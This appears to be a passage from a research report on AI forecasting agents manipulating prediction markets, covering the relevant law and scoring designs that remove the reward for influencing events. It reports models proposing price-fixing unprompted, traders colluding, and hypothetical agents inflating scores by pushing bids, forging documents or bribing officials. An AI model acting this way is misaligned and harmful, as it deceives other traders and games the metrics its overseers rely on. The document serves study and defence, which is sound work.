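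OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the models tested, then read the records and rated how illegal the conduct looked on a scale of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and an early version of Grok 3 in 19%. These ratings don't measure how much money the schemes made. All these models are now old, and they were told that risk checks were another system's job, which may have made them less careful.

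Proposing a scheme is also easier than carrying it out. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) let traders based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, send one message per round. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened the others and none responded when one deviated. Tran and Yu also tested nine agents in a pricing game without training them. Only GPT-5.2 responded to price cuts strongly enough to count as punishment. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level.

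The price-fixing doesn't carry over easily to prediction markets. The auctions had six traders and a built-in way to contact them, whereas an agent on a large exchange would have to find out who the other traders were and reach them some other way. But the models' readiness to try does carry over, because they needed only a profit goal and a way to send messages, and an agent with an email account and a brokerage login would have both.

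### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to raise their profits at other people's expense without sending any messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders privately know something about an asset's value. Large orders reveal what they know and move the price against them, so they would all earn more if they all traded less. In Tran and Yu's version of the market, two such traders acting as a perfect cartel would trade about 25% less than if they competed, and earn an eighth more.

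Dou and colleagues found that traders using reinforcement learning came to hold back in this way "without agreement, communication, or intent", which made prices less informative. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. This objection is largely about the word "collusion", since the traders on the other side get worse prices either way.

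Dou and colleagues identify two reasons why the learners hold back. When there is little random trading and many investors ignore information about the asset's value, the learners restrain themselves because a suspicious price movement triggers aggressive trading by the other learners. Under other conditions, they give up on large orders too early, because a learner that loses on one through bad luck rarely tries again. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this second behavior "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

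Tran and Yu tested whether the traders were enforcing the restraint. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and compared the rival's behavior in both versions. In their main test, the learners had closed 86% of the gap between competition and a full cartel, but the rival never reacted and the more aggressive trader made more money. This fits the explanation based on bad luck. With very little random trading, the rival responded only weakly, and trading more aggressively was still profitable.

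Something similar could happen on a prediction market if a few AI agents held most of the good information about a thinly traded contract. The price would take longer to reflect what they knew, which would make it a worse benchmark for other forecasters. But the traders in the experiments profit by trading less. They don't push the price away from the truth or interfere with the event, so the experiments are weak evidence that a forecaster would learn to do either.

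### Learning depends on what a model tries

Tran and Yu's experiments with language models are more useful for judging whether training would teach manipulation. They trained small models to set prices against a scripted rival that undercut them in about half the rounds. A price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds and more than recovered its cost, but none of the language models learned to start one. In nine runs of the main experiment, each model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut, too rarely for training to strengthen the behavior.

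Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and let the model learn from the result. All four models trained this way learned to start price wars, though mostly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one. Simple programs that tried every price found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs without help, but needed 30 times as much experience.

The language models instead learned to match the rival's last price. When two copies of the same trained model competed, they usually settled on prices about twice their costs and made roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. In four of the nine runs, the matching also made undercutting unprofitable. Copies of one model could therefore sustain a cartel, if only weakly, even though nobody had trained them to do so.

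If this holds for larger models, rewarding profit would strengthen only the forms of manipulation that a model already attempts. An agent that never tries to forge a screenshot can't be rewarded for it. But models in the auctions tried price-fixing in many games with no training, so rewarding profit could strengthen behavior like that. An agent could also easily discover by accident that it can push a bid, because posting a higher offer is an ordinary part of trading.

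Tran and Yu trained language models in games with two firms. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current forecasters have. A stronger model might think of the price war in advance instead of discovering it by trial and error.

### No documented case so far

There appears to be no documented case of an AI forecaster manipulating a live prediction market. The known incidents involve people, or accounts whose owners and methods are unknown. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (August 2026) reported that several manipulators had recently been discovered on Kalshi and Polymarket. It also described a man who had released fake polls but said he wasn't trying to profit from them. A critic in the report complained that the exchanges catch people only after the fact.

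The absence of known cases is weak evidence that agents don't manipulate markets. The forecasters in published training experiments had no way to manipulate a market, and few published trials have given language models real money. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a person, a simple program or a language model controls a Polymarket wallet.

A developer's own records would reveal the crudest attempts at manipulation. If software logs every email, post and order, along with the agent's forecasts and holdings at the time, a reviewer can look for messages to anyone who could affect an event in which the agent has a stake. The exchange sees only the orders. Even when the prediction market and the market for the underlying asset both publish their trades, it may be impossible to tell which trades came from the same trader. Dai and colleagues, for example, couldn't match the Bitcoin trades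 on Binance to accounts on Polymarket.

Price-pushing leaves a pattern in the order records. A reviewer would look for small bids shortly before a benchmark values its accounts, offers that the agent cancels soon afterwards, and trades in the underlying asset just before a contract settles. A single bid for one contract could be innocent, but an agent that posts one before every valuation is probably inflating its score.

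Detecting subtler influence would require an experiment. Tran and Yu's method needs a copy of the market, and nobody can copy a live exchange, so they suggest comparing similar markets instead. A developer could let an agent forecast every question but bar it from trading or sending messages on a random half, then check whether its forecasts came true more often on the half where it was free to do so. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% with 80% power would take about 1,570 questions in each half. Effects on prices should show up sooner, because a price a week later depends less on luck than a yes/no outcome does. Rasooly and Rozzi needed only 817 markets to measure how much of a five-point push to prices remained.

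## Do the law and exchange rules reach an AI trader?

In the United States, a person who rigs a price to win a bet can face fines, a trading ban or criminal charges. If an AI agent did this without being told to, it is less clear that anyone would have broken the law, because the rule against price manipulation depends on intent.

### The two main bans

The CFTC enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers event contracts mainly because the agency treats many of them as swaps. The CFTC explains that the Act's definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out if an event happens, provided the event has a "potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". State gambling regulators dispute this reading in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. If the CFTC loses, its power over these markets would weaken,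 though it says an event contract can also be a futures contract, which the Act covers too.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information* forbids using a "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap. It also forbids manipulating, or trying to manipulate, the price of a swap or a commodity. For each case of manipulation, the statute allows a civil penalty of $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is greater, and the CFTC can also bar the trader from every registered exchange. Price manipulation is also a crime under another section of the U.S. Code.

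According to the CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), to prove price manipulation the agency must show that the trader could influence the price and specifically intended to create one that didn't reflect legitimate supply and demand. Recklessness isn't enough to meet the intent requirement. The agency must also show that the price was artificial and that the trader caused it.

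Recklessness is enough to break the rule against deception. The CFTC defines it as conduct that "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that the person almost certainly knew what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes don't break the rule. The agency doesn't have to show that the price moved, that anyone believed the deception or that anyone lost money.

Lawyers disagree about whether a trader who tells no lies can break the deception rule by trading recklessly. In one article, the law firm Clifford Chance objects to the CFTC's claim that it can prosecute people who "recklessly" affect prices through genuine trades on the open market. In another, the firm argues that Congress borrowed the wording from securities law and so must have meant to apply the same standard of intent. The CFTC had already cited securities cases in which courts accepted recklessness.

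Section 4c(a) of the Act also bans spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and wash sales, in which one person is in effect both buyer and seller. Wash sales are a particular risk for a developer who runs many copies of an agent on separate accounts, because two copies could trade with each other.

### What exchanges have to do

Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets*, a registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must monitor its members and enforce its own rules. But an exchange can certify that a new contract complies and list it without waiting for the CFTC's review, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the exchange, which earns money when people trade the contract, is the first to judge whether someone could rig it.

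These duties apply to Kalshi and to Polymarket's small US exchange, but not to an unregistered exchange abroad. The ban on deception is broader and covers "any swap", not only those on registered exchanges. It is less certain how far the ban reaches trades on offshore, blockchain-based markets. Later CFTC rules may address the treatment of blockchain-based markets and exchanges' basic duties (KPMG, 2026).

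Both exchanges let software trade, so an agent doesn't break a rule merely by being automated.

The CFTC spent much of 2026 writing rules for prediction markets. In June it proposed a test for deciding when contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal acts are against the public interest. One factor is the threat to market integrity. In October the agency proposed to write into its rules that it alone, not the states, has authority over contracts on sport, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

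In November the CFTC adopted a final rule on reporting for certain fully collateralized contracts, in which traders put up their maximum loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). That should make it easier to find the person behind a suspicious account, but exchanges can't tell from a name whether a person or a language model chose the trades.

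### An agent that nobody told to manipulate

Suppose an agent raises the bid on a contract it holds, only because the benchmark uses that price to value its account. The ban on price manipulation would fit a human who did this to inflate a score fairly well, if a court accepted that the new price was artificial.

An AI agent can't be the defendant, because the bans apply to "any person", which the Act defines to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. The CFTC would have to bring its case against a human or a company. It reads the word "indirectly" in the Act to cover someone who has a third party, such as a broker, place the trades, so an owner who told an agent to manipulate a price couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent. But the CFTC would still have to prove that the owner specifically intended the manipulation. In this example, no human did.

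Another clause of the Act makes people and companies responsible for what an "agent, or other person acting for" them does within the scope of the agent's employment. A court might decide that this includes software, in which case the trades would legally be the owner's. It would then have to decide whether software can intend anything and whether that intent would count as the owner's. No court appears to have ruled on either point for an AI agent that manipulated a market on its own.

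In United States v. Coscia (2017), the best-known criminal case about trading software, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a trader who had hired a programmer to write software that placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. The case was easier to prove because the trader had asked for the manipulation, and the programmer testified about what the trader had wanted. If reinforcement learning produces a strategy, there may be no such request for a witness to describe.

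Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, at least when the agent deceives somebody. If a careful developer's agent unexpectedly sent a forged document, the developer would probably have been negligent at worst. Recklessness would be much easier to argue if the developer saw the forgery in the logs and let the agent continue.

Many cases would fall between these two. A developer who gives an agent a profit goal and an email account can't easily claim the trouble was unforeseeable, since models in the simulated auctions proposed price-fixing under similar conditions. But one court decision that the CFTC cites requires a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it, and a few simulations may not prove the danger was that obvious.

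This standard could give developers a reason not to read their logs. The CFTC weakens that reason somewhat, because it doesn't need proof of actual knowledge and may count a failure to supervise against the company. In 2011 the Petroleum Marketers Association of America asked the CFTC to require more, including logs for automated traders and an internal notice whenever someone significantly changed the code. The CFTC declined, saying this was outside the scope of the rules it was writing.

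Large companies raise a further problem because knowledge may be split among employees. One engineer may know that the benchmark values accounts at the bid, another may give the agent permission to post its own orders, and a third may notice odd bids before each valuation. In a 1987 case about currency reporting, a federal appeals court added employees' knowledge together and attributed the total to their bank. Other appeals courts have rejected or doubted this approach in fraud cases and want at least one person with a guilty state of mind. The CFTC said it would follow the law of whichever court had jurisdiction. Even combining employees' knowledge wouldn't settle whether a model's own reasoning counts.

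Senator Carl Levin had suggested requiring traders to show that their conduct wasn't manipulative, which would have avoided much of this. The CFTC instead left the burden of proof on whoever brings the case. That burden is heavier than usual with AI agents, because the developer holds most of the records.

The law fits some of an agent's possible tactics much better than others. The table applies the rules to each one, and none of these applications has a court ruling behind it:

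| What the agent does | Closest ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the bid just before a valuation | Price manipulation | No human specifically intended it |
| Forges a screenshot or spreads a false rumor | Deception | A human or company must have been at least reckless |
| Buys Bitcoin seconds before a contract settles | Price manipulation | Telling it apart from ordinary buying, and finding intent |
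| Sends an official a truthful email urging a decision | Possibly none | No lie and no artificial price |
| Trades less to hide what it knows | Probably none | The Act doesn't oblige traders to reveal private information |

The Di Placido case is a partial precedent for the Bitcoin row. In that case, a trader deliberately passed up better prices to influence an average settlement price. The CFTC said an artificial price was a "reasonably probable consequence" of such trading. It also said it would apply the deception rule across markets as far as the law allows, so trading on one exchange to win a contract on another wouldn't exempt a manipulator from the rule.

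The truthful email is the biggest gap in relying on the law to remove the reward for influence, because persuading the official improves the agent's expected score just as much when the email is entirely true. An agent in an unpaid tournament holds no contracts, so these bans might not apply to it even if it lied.

### Developers, benchmark operators and account holders

The account holder is the easiest to pursue, because the exchange has its name and a record of its orders. In Prediction Arena, the researchers supplied the money, the accounts, the prompt and the trading software, so any complaint would probably have started with them. Neither the Act nor the 2011 rules imposes a special duty of care on people who let a language model trade. In practice, the account holder's best defense would be evidence of supervision, such as limits on what the agent could do and a record of stopping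 it when it misbehaved.

A benchmark operator that only keeps score is in a stronger legal position. Valuing accounts at the bid may encourage manipulation, but it is a common accounting method and deceives nobody. The operator's position would weaken if it knew entrants were pushing prices and kept publishing the rankings as a measure of forecasting.

The company that built the underlying model is usually even less likely to be liable. The Act also covers anyone who willfully helps another person break it, but a company selling a general-purpose model normally knows nothing about a particular trade. A forecasting company that trains an agent on profits from live trading and then runs it on customers' accounts would be much more exposed to liability, because it chose the reward and can see the orders.

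### Insider trading in 2026

American law allows some trades on private information. A farmer, for example, may trade on knowledge of the coming harvest. But the CFTC says a trader may break the deception rule by using important nonpublic information in breach of an existing duty, or by obtaining it through fraud.

On 22 April 2026 Kalshi published disciplinary notices against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Kalshi found that they had broken its Rule 5.17(z). Two settled and the third contested the case. The federal rule is hard to apply to candidates, because a candidate who plans to drop out hasn't stolen that information from anyone. Candidates can also change the result, so an exchange has good reason to bar them from these markets whatever they know.

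In its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, the CFTC alleges that an active-duty member of the US Army used classified intelligence about a military operation, Absolute Resolve, to trade on Polymarket. The legal theory is simpler than with the candidates, because people with access to classified information have a clear duty not to use it for themselves.

Cases of trading on inside information may be harder. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* says recent events show how hard it is in practice to apply the deception rule to them. An AI agent with access to its owner's work email could make this harder still, because it might trade on a confidential message the owner had never read.

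### Losing to an insider

Insiders also make trading profit a worse measure of forecasting. Suppose that public information makes an event exactly 50% likely, and an agent that has worked this out buys contracts at 48 cents. When the seller is an ordinary trader, the agent makes 2 cents on average before fees. When the seller is an insider who knows that the event won't happen, the agent loses all 48 cents. If x is the share of its purchases that come from insiders, its average profit in cents is

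2(1 − x) − 48x = 2 − 50x

The profit disappears once insiders make up 4% of the sellers. An agent that read the public evidence perfectly would then lose money, and its record would look the same as a slightly bad forecaster's.

The danger is greatest when a price looks most attractive. FutureSearch's forecast on SpaceX launches was far from the market price, and an outsider can't tell from the price whether the crowd had made a mistake or someone who knew the launch schedule was selling.

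Scoring probabilities against the market price doesn't solve this. If insiders push the price to 90% when the event will happen and to 10% when it won't, the market's Brier score is 0.01. An agent that can't see the price and correctly reports 50% scores 0.25, so its Alpha Score is −0.24. Ranking agents by their own Brier scores is fairer if none of them can see the price, because they all lack the same information.

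## Scoring and training designs that remove the reward for influence

The law does not clearly prohibit an agent from changing an event by honest persuasion. A developer who wants a forecaster that gains nothing from influencing events therefore has to change its reward or limit what it can do. Researchers have proposed several new rewards, but the evidence for them so far consists of proofs and small simulations.

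### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. A random draw decides what happens to each answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", which means that nobody ever sees the answer. Software then waits for the real result and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule:

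R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, F is the true result, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. Only erased answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by giving the answer that would be right if nobody read it. An unread answer can't change the event's probability, so the usual proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty applies again.

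Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone read it, the company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

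Users therefore get a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it, which is sometimes what they want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prove the forecast wrong by acting on it. A regulator worried about a bank run would want to know how likely one was without the forecast, but a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money after reading it would need to know how likely a run was once people had seen the forecast.

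The design also keeps some forecasts from readers. A company that answers 10,000 questions a month and erases one in 50 would have 200 scored answers a month to train on. Because chance alone decides which answers people read, the company could also check whether publication affects outcomes. If published forecasts come true more or less often than erased ones, publication is probably changing events.

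Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A forecasting company could easily make this mistake by hiding one copy's answer while other copies of the same model answered the same question for customers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also identifies interactions between oracles as a factor in the design's safety. The oracle must also optimize only for its reward on the current question. If it optimized for later rewards too, it could use its published answers to make future events easier to predict.

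The design assumes the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. An agent with an email account could still make an event more certain, and it would score better for doing so whenever an erasure followed. Making erasures rare doesn't help, because it reduces the reward for influence and the reward for accuracy in the same proportion.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecaster that may submit only a whole-number percentage, with no explanation, comes close to this. It can't write a persuasive argument, but it can still make a self-fulfilling forecast because people read the number.

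### Paying the difference between two forecasters

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, leaves the forecasts public and changes what they are compared with. Each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's, or minus the average of its rivals' scores if there are several. Suppose the forecasters report p and r and the event's true probability is q. With Brier scores, where lower is better, the expected difference is

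[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)² − (r − q)²

The unpredictability term, q(1 − q), cancels. If the two forecasts are equal, the difference is zero whatever q is, so neither forecaster gains when the event becomes easier to predict.

Hudson describes a hospital deciding whether to give a patient extra care. The patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If a single forecaster reports both numbers truthfully, the patient gets the care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster claims instead that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it and the expected score improves to 0.09, because death without the care is easier to predict than survival with it. Nobody discovers the lie, since the patient never receives the care.

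Now suppose there are two forecasters and the hospital judges each option by the more favorable forecast. If one lies and the other reports 20%, the patient gets the care and the liar's expected score is worse by (0.95 − 0.20)², or 0.5625. If both lie, they tie at zero, but either could gain 0.5625 by telling the truth, so lying is unstable.

Hudson proved that this works generally when all forecasters know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster gains by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the option it would choose if it knew the truth. Forecasts about rejected options may still be somewhat wrong, because nobody scores them. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that subtract rivals' scores in this way can give this guarantee. Ordinary training is therefore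 unlikely to provide it by accident.

The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose an action with the help of a model's forecasts, and Hudson deliberately let training reward the model for its effect on that choice. With an ordinary score, the model became very accurate about the action the user chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When Hudson scored the model against a copy of itself, its accuracy across all actions and the user's results kept improving.

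Hudson then tried to retrain models that had already learned to manipulate the user's choice. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other worked faster than removing the reward for influence, which is roughly what training on past events does. This is encouraging, but the models were not language models, and they could influence the world only through the user's choice.

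Most public forecasts don't come with a list of options. For these, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a longer account of the same research, proposes publishing one forecast first and keeping the rival's hidden until the event is over. In the earlier example, a forecast of p gives the event a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p. The rival sees p and reports the resulting probability exactly, so the first forecaster loses by the square of its error. A forecast of 0% or 100% loses by 0.04, while the accurate forecast of 50%, which had the worst ordinary Brier score, ties.

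This makes the published forecast accurate but doesn't make the forecaster prefer good outcomes. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true and get the same score, zero. If the organizer chooses at random which forecast to publish, an accurate forecast may no longer be an equilibrium.

### When the rivals disagree

The guarantee depends on the rivals having the same information. If a forecaster honestly reports a probability of q and its rival reports r, the forecaster's expected lead is (r − q)², so it gains when the event's probability moves away from its rival's forecast. Suppose the rival reports 60% and the true probability is 70%. The honest forecaster's expected lead is 0.01. If it can push the probability to 90% and report that, its expected lead grows to 0.09.

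Joint scoring can even reward a forecaster for making events less predictable. If the rival has said 95%, a forecaster that can turn the event into a toss-up gains a lead of about 0.20 in Brier score. An uninformed rival that always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and subtracting that constant leaves the original incentive to influence events unchanged.

*Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* acknowledges the problem. Its author spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. The paper instead proposes having copies of one model compete, since they know the same things. This works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. If a model expects its copy to give the same answer it does, it expects to tie whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to be honest.

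Collusion is a similar problem. Two rivals' scores always add up to zero, so they can't both gain points by colluding. But neither loses points if both tell the same lie, so a small outside incentive, such as a contract that pays if the hospital withholds care, could be enough to make them do it.

Cooperation can sometimes help when there are three or more forecasters. If the decision-maker averages their forecasts and they all underrate the best option, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average enough to change the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proved that the guarantee holds again if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because all but one of them can jointly correct the error and profit from it.

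The training method GRPO already does something close to joint scoring, because it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. It then divides by the spread of the group's scores. Without that division, the result is Hudson's formula multiplied by a constant, which is three quarters for four attempts. But an attempt that influences the event by email still scores higher than the others, because once it acts, it has information that the other copies of the model lack.

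A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* gives a blunter example, in which a forecaster bribes the favorite to leave a presidential race and then bets on the other candidate. A respondent concedes the point and adds that, by default, predictive models can only make predictions. Joint scoring therefore needs the same restriction on tools as the counterfactual oracle.

### Why a market doesn't give the same protection

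Joint scoring protects against influence because rivals with equal forecasts have nothing at stake in the outcome. A prediction market is also zero-sum before fees, but it lacks this protection because the two sides of a trade always have a stake. Suppose one trader sells another 1,000 Yes contracts at 60 cents. The buyer makes $400 if the event happens and loses $600 if it doesn't, and the seller's results are the reverse. The outcome makes a $1,000 difference to each trader, even if both think that 60% is exactly right.

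Another commenter on the same post suggests giving every trader a twin with the same knowledge and making the pair's earnings zero-sum. A developer could try this by rewarding an agent for its profit minus its twin's. If both held 1,000 Yes contracts, an email that made the event more likely would raise their profits equally, so the agent would earn no reward for sending it. But the agent could still get ahead by buying more contracts than its twin before sending the email, or by buying first so that its twin pays a higher price.

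### Forecasting the result of each possible response

A forecast of Covid-19 cases can turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose many cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. No single probability is then correct, but a forecaster can correctly give a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Boeken and colleagues use this example to argue for conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each level of the variable through which the forecast affects the outcome. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under different levels of pollution.

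Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the variable it is conditioned on blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. This is hard to meet. For example, conditioning a forecast of a bank run on whether the central bank lends money isn't enough, because depositors can also read the forecast and react to it.

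The options must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not each dish, so the forecaster can still steer the diner toward a dish whose result is easy to predict. More detailed options fix this, and Hudson shows how to search them efficiently with joint scoring. Repeatedly splitting 1,000 options in half takes about ten comparisons.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues proved that no such rule does so for every way people might respond to the forecasts. The forecaster is scored only on the response people choose, so it can raise its score by steering them to the one with the most predictable result, as the lone forecaster did in the hospital.

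One remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. In the hospital example, it could earn one point if the patient lives, plus up to half a point for accuracy. Lying about the care would reduce the patient's chance of survival, lowering the forecaster's expected score by 0.7 points, more than it could gain in accuracy. For this to work, the hospital must know its own goals and that the options differ in value by more than the accuracy bonus. The forecaster would still gain from falsifying the record of who survived. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* objects that basing the reward on people's later reports of satisfaction encourages bribes and threats.

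The other remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to estimate the forecast's error without the unpredictability term. If a forecaster gives the same probability p to n similar events and a share s of them happen, the score is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, the second term cancels the error that luck adds to the first. If the forecast is 70% and six of ten events happen, the score is 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. Luck can still make a single score misleading, but an honest forecaster that knows the true probability has an expected score of zero, however predictable the events are. This removes the reward for making the events more certain, whether by email or any other means. But a forecaster that is unsure of the true probability could still reduce its expected error by influencing the events so that they happen with a probability it knows.

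This method needs at least two comparable events under each condition, so it could suit loan applications but not a single election or war. In an older method, which Boeken and colleagues also discuss, the decision-maker chooses partly at random and gives more weight to scores from unlikely choices. If the hospital withheld care from a random 1% of patients, each of those patients' results would count 100 times. Honest forecasting would then be the best strategy, but few hospitals would agree to this.

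Conditional forecasts also help when developers keep retraining a model because its forecasts change the data. Boeken and colleagues' result implies that retraining once with enough data is sufficient if the chosen variable blocks every route of influence and every response still happens sometimes. They acknowledge that the assumption about blocked routes may be hard to justify in practice.

### A fixed fee and an audit

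Chan proved that audits can't make a proper scoring rule fully honest when the forecast affects the event, but also found a simple scheme that works. The forecaster receives a fixed fee k, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between its report and the true probability:

Expected reward = k − c × D(r, p)

Here D(r, p) is the chance that an audit catches the forecaster reporting r when the true probability is p, and c is the penalty. D is lowest when r equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. The outcome no longer affects the reward, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

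Chan doubts that anyone can fine an algorithm, but in reinforcement learning a lower reward serves as a fine. The auditor's mistakes are a harder problem. If its estimate is ten points too high, the forecast that earns the highest reward is also ten points too high. The forecaster would also gain by persuading the auditor that a false number was right.

The closest practical example is the system Chai and colleagues trained on grades for its reasoning. Grading the reasoning doesn't require a known probability, but a model can still tailor its reasoning to the grader.

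### What a developer can do now

Even without a perfect scoring rule, developers can take away an agent's means of influence by keeping its forecasts secret. Foresight Arena reveals forecasts after the entry deadline, while the events may still be open, so readers have time to react. Waiting until each event is over would prevent that, but nobody could use the forecasts before then.

Read-only tools prevent an agent from sending emails or posting online. A live web browser isn't fully read-only, because even opening a link can sometimes trigger an action on a website. A stored copy of the web is safer but goes out of date. An agent trained on events that have already resolved can't influence them, though it may find leaked answers.

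Position caps work better if they limit the number of contracts rather than the money spent, because the same money buys a much larger stake when contracts are cheap. A cap of 300 contracts limits the stake to $300 at any price, provided it applies to all copies of the agent combined. A cap may achieve little in training because standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so cutting every profit to a tenth leaves the comparison between honest trading and manipulation unchanged.

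If the agent must hold its contracts until they settle, scoring only final payouts removes the reward for pushing up the bid, but the developer may wait months for a result. Excluding contracts whose outcome one person or instrument can determine makes outcome manipulation harder. A strict version of this rule would exclude the daily temperature contracts that dominated Prediction Arena, so developers would lose a convenient source of quick results.

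The table shows what each measure does when a developer uses it alone:

| Measure | Scoring forecasts | Paper trading | Real-money trading | Training on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal output until the event is over | Readers can't react; emails still pay | Readers can't react; emails still pay | Impossible, because other traders see the orders | Works if only sealed output earns a reward |
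| Read-only tools | No emails or posts; published forecasts can still sway readers | No emails or posts; published trades can still sway readers | No emails or posts; orders still move prices | Model can't learn to send emails or posts |
| Use only resolved events | No influence; leaked answers still pay | No influence; leaked answers still pay | Impossible | No influence; leaked answers still pay |
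| Cap positions | Doesn't apply | Smaller stake in the event | Smaller stake in the event | Little effect if training rescales rewards |
| Score only the final result | No gain from moving later prices; a market baseline can still be pushed | No gain from a higher bid; changing the event still pays | No gain from a higher bid; changing the event still pays | No reward for a higher bid; changing an open event still pays |
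| Leave out contracts one actor can change | Influence is harder but still pays | Influence is harder but still pays | Influence is harder but still pays | Fewer chances to learn outcome manipulation |

These measures work best together. With sealed output and read-only tools, an agent that only forecasts or trades on paper still has a stake in open events but almost no way to affect them. An agent that trades with real money always has a way to affect them, because other people can see its orders and act on the price. Placing small orders in busy markets reduces this influence but doesn't eliminate it.

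The restrictions protect a trained model only while they remain in place. For models that may later receive more tools, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* suggests adding training cases in which a forecast could manipulate a simple simulated decision-maker. Joint scoring would give the model no reward for doing so. The paper warns that a model might learn to behave well only in those cases, so a developer would still need to test it in situations that don't resemble them.
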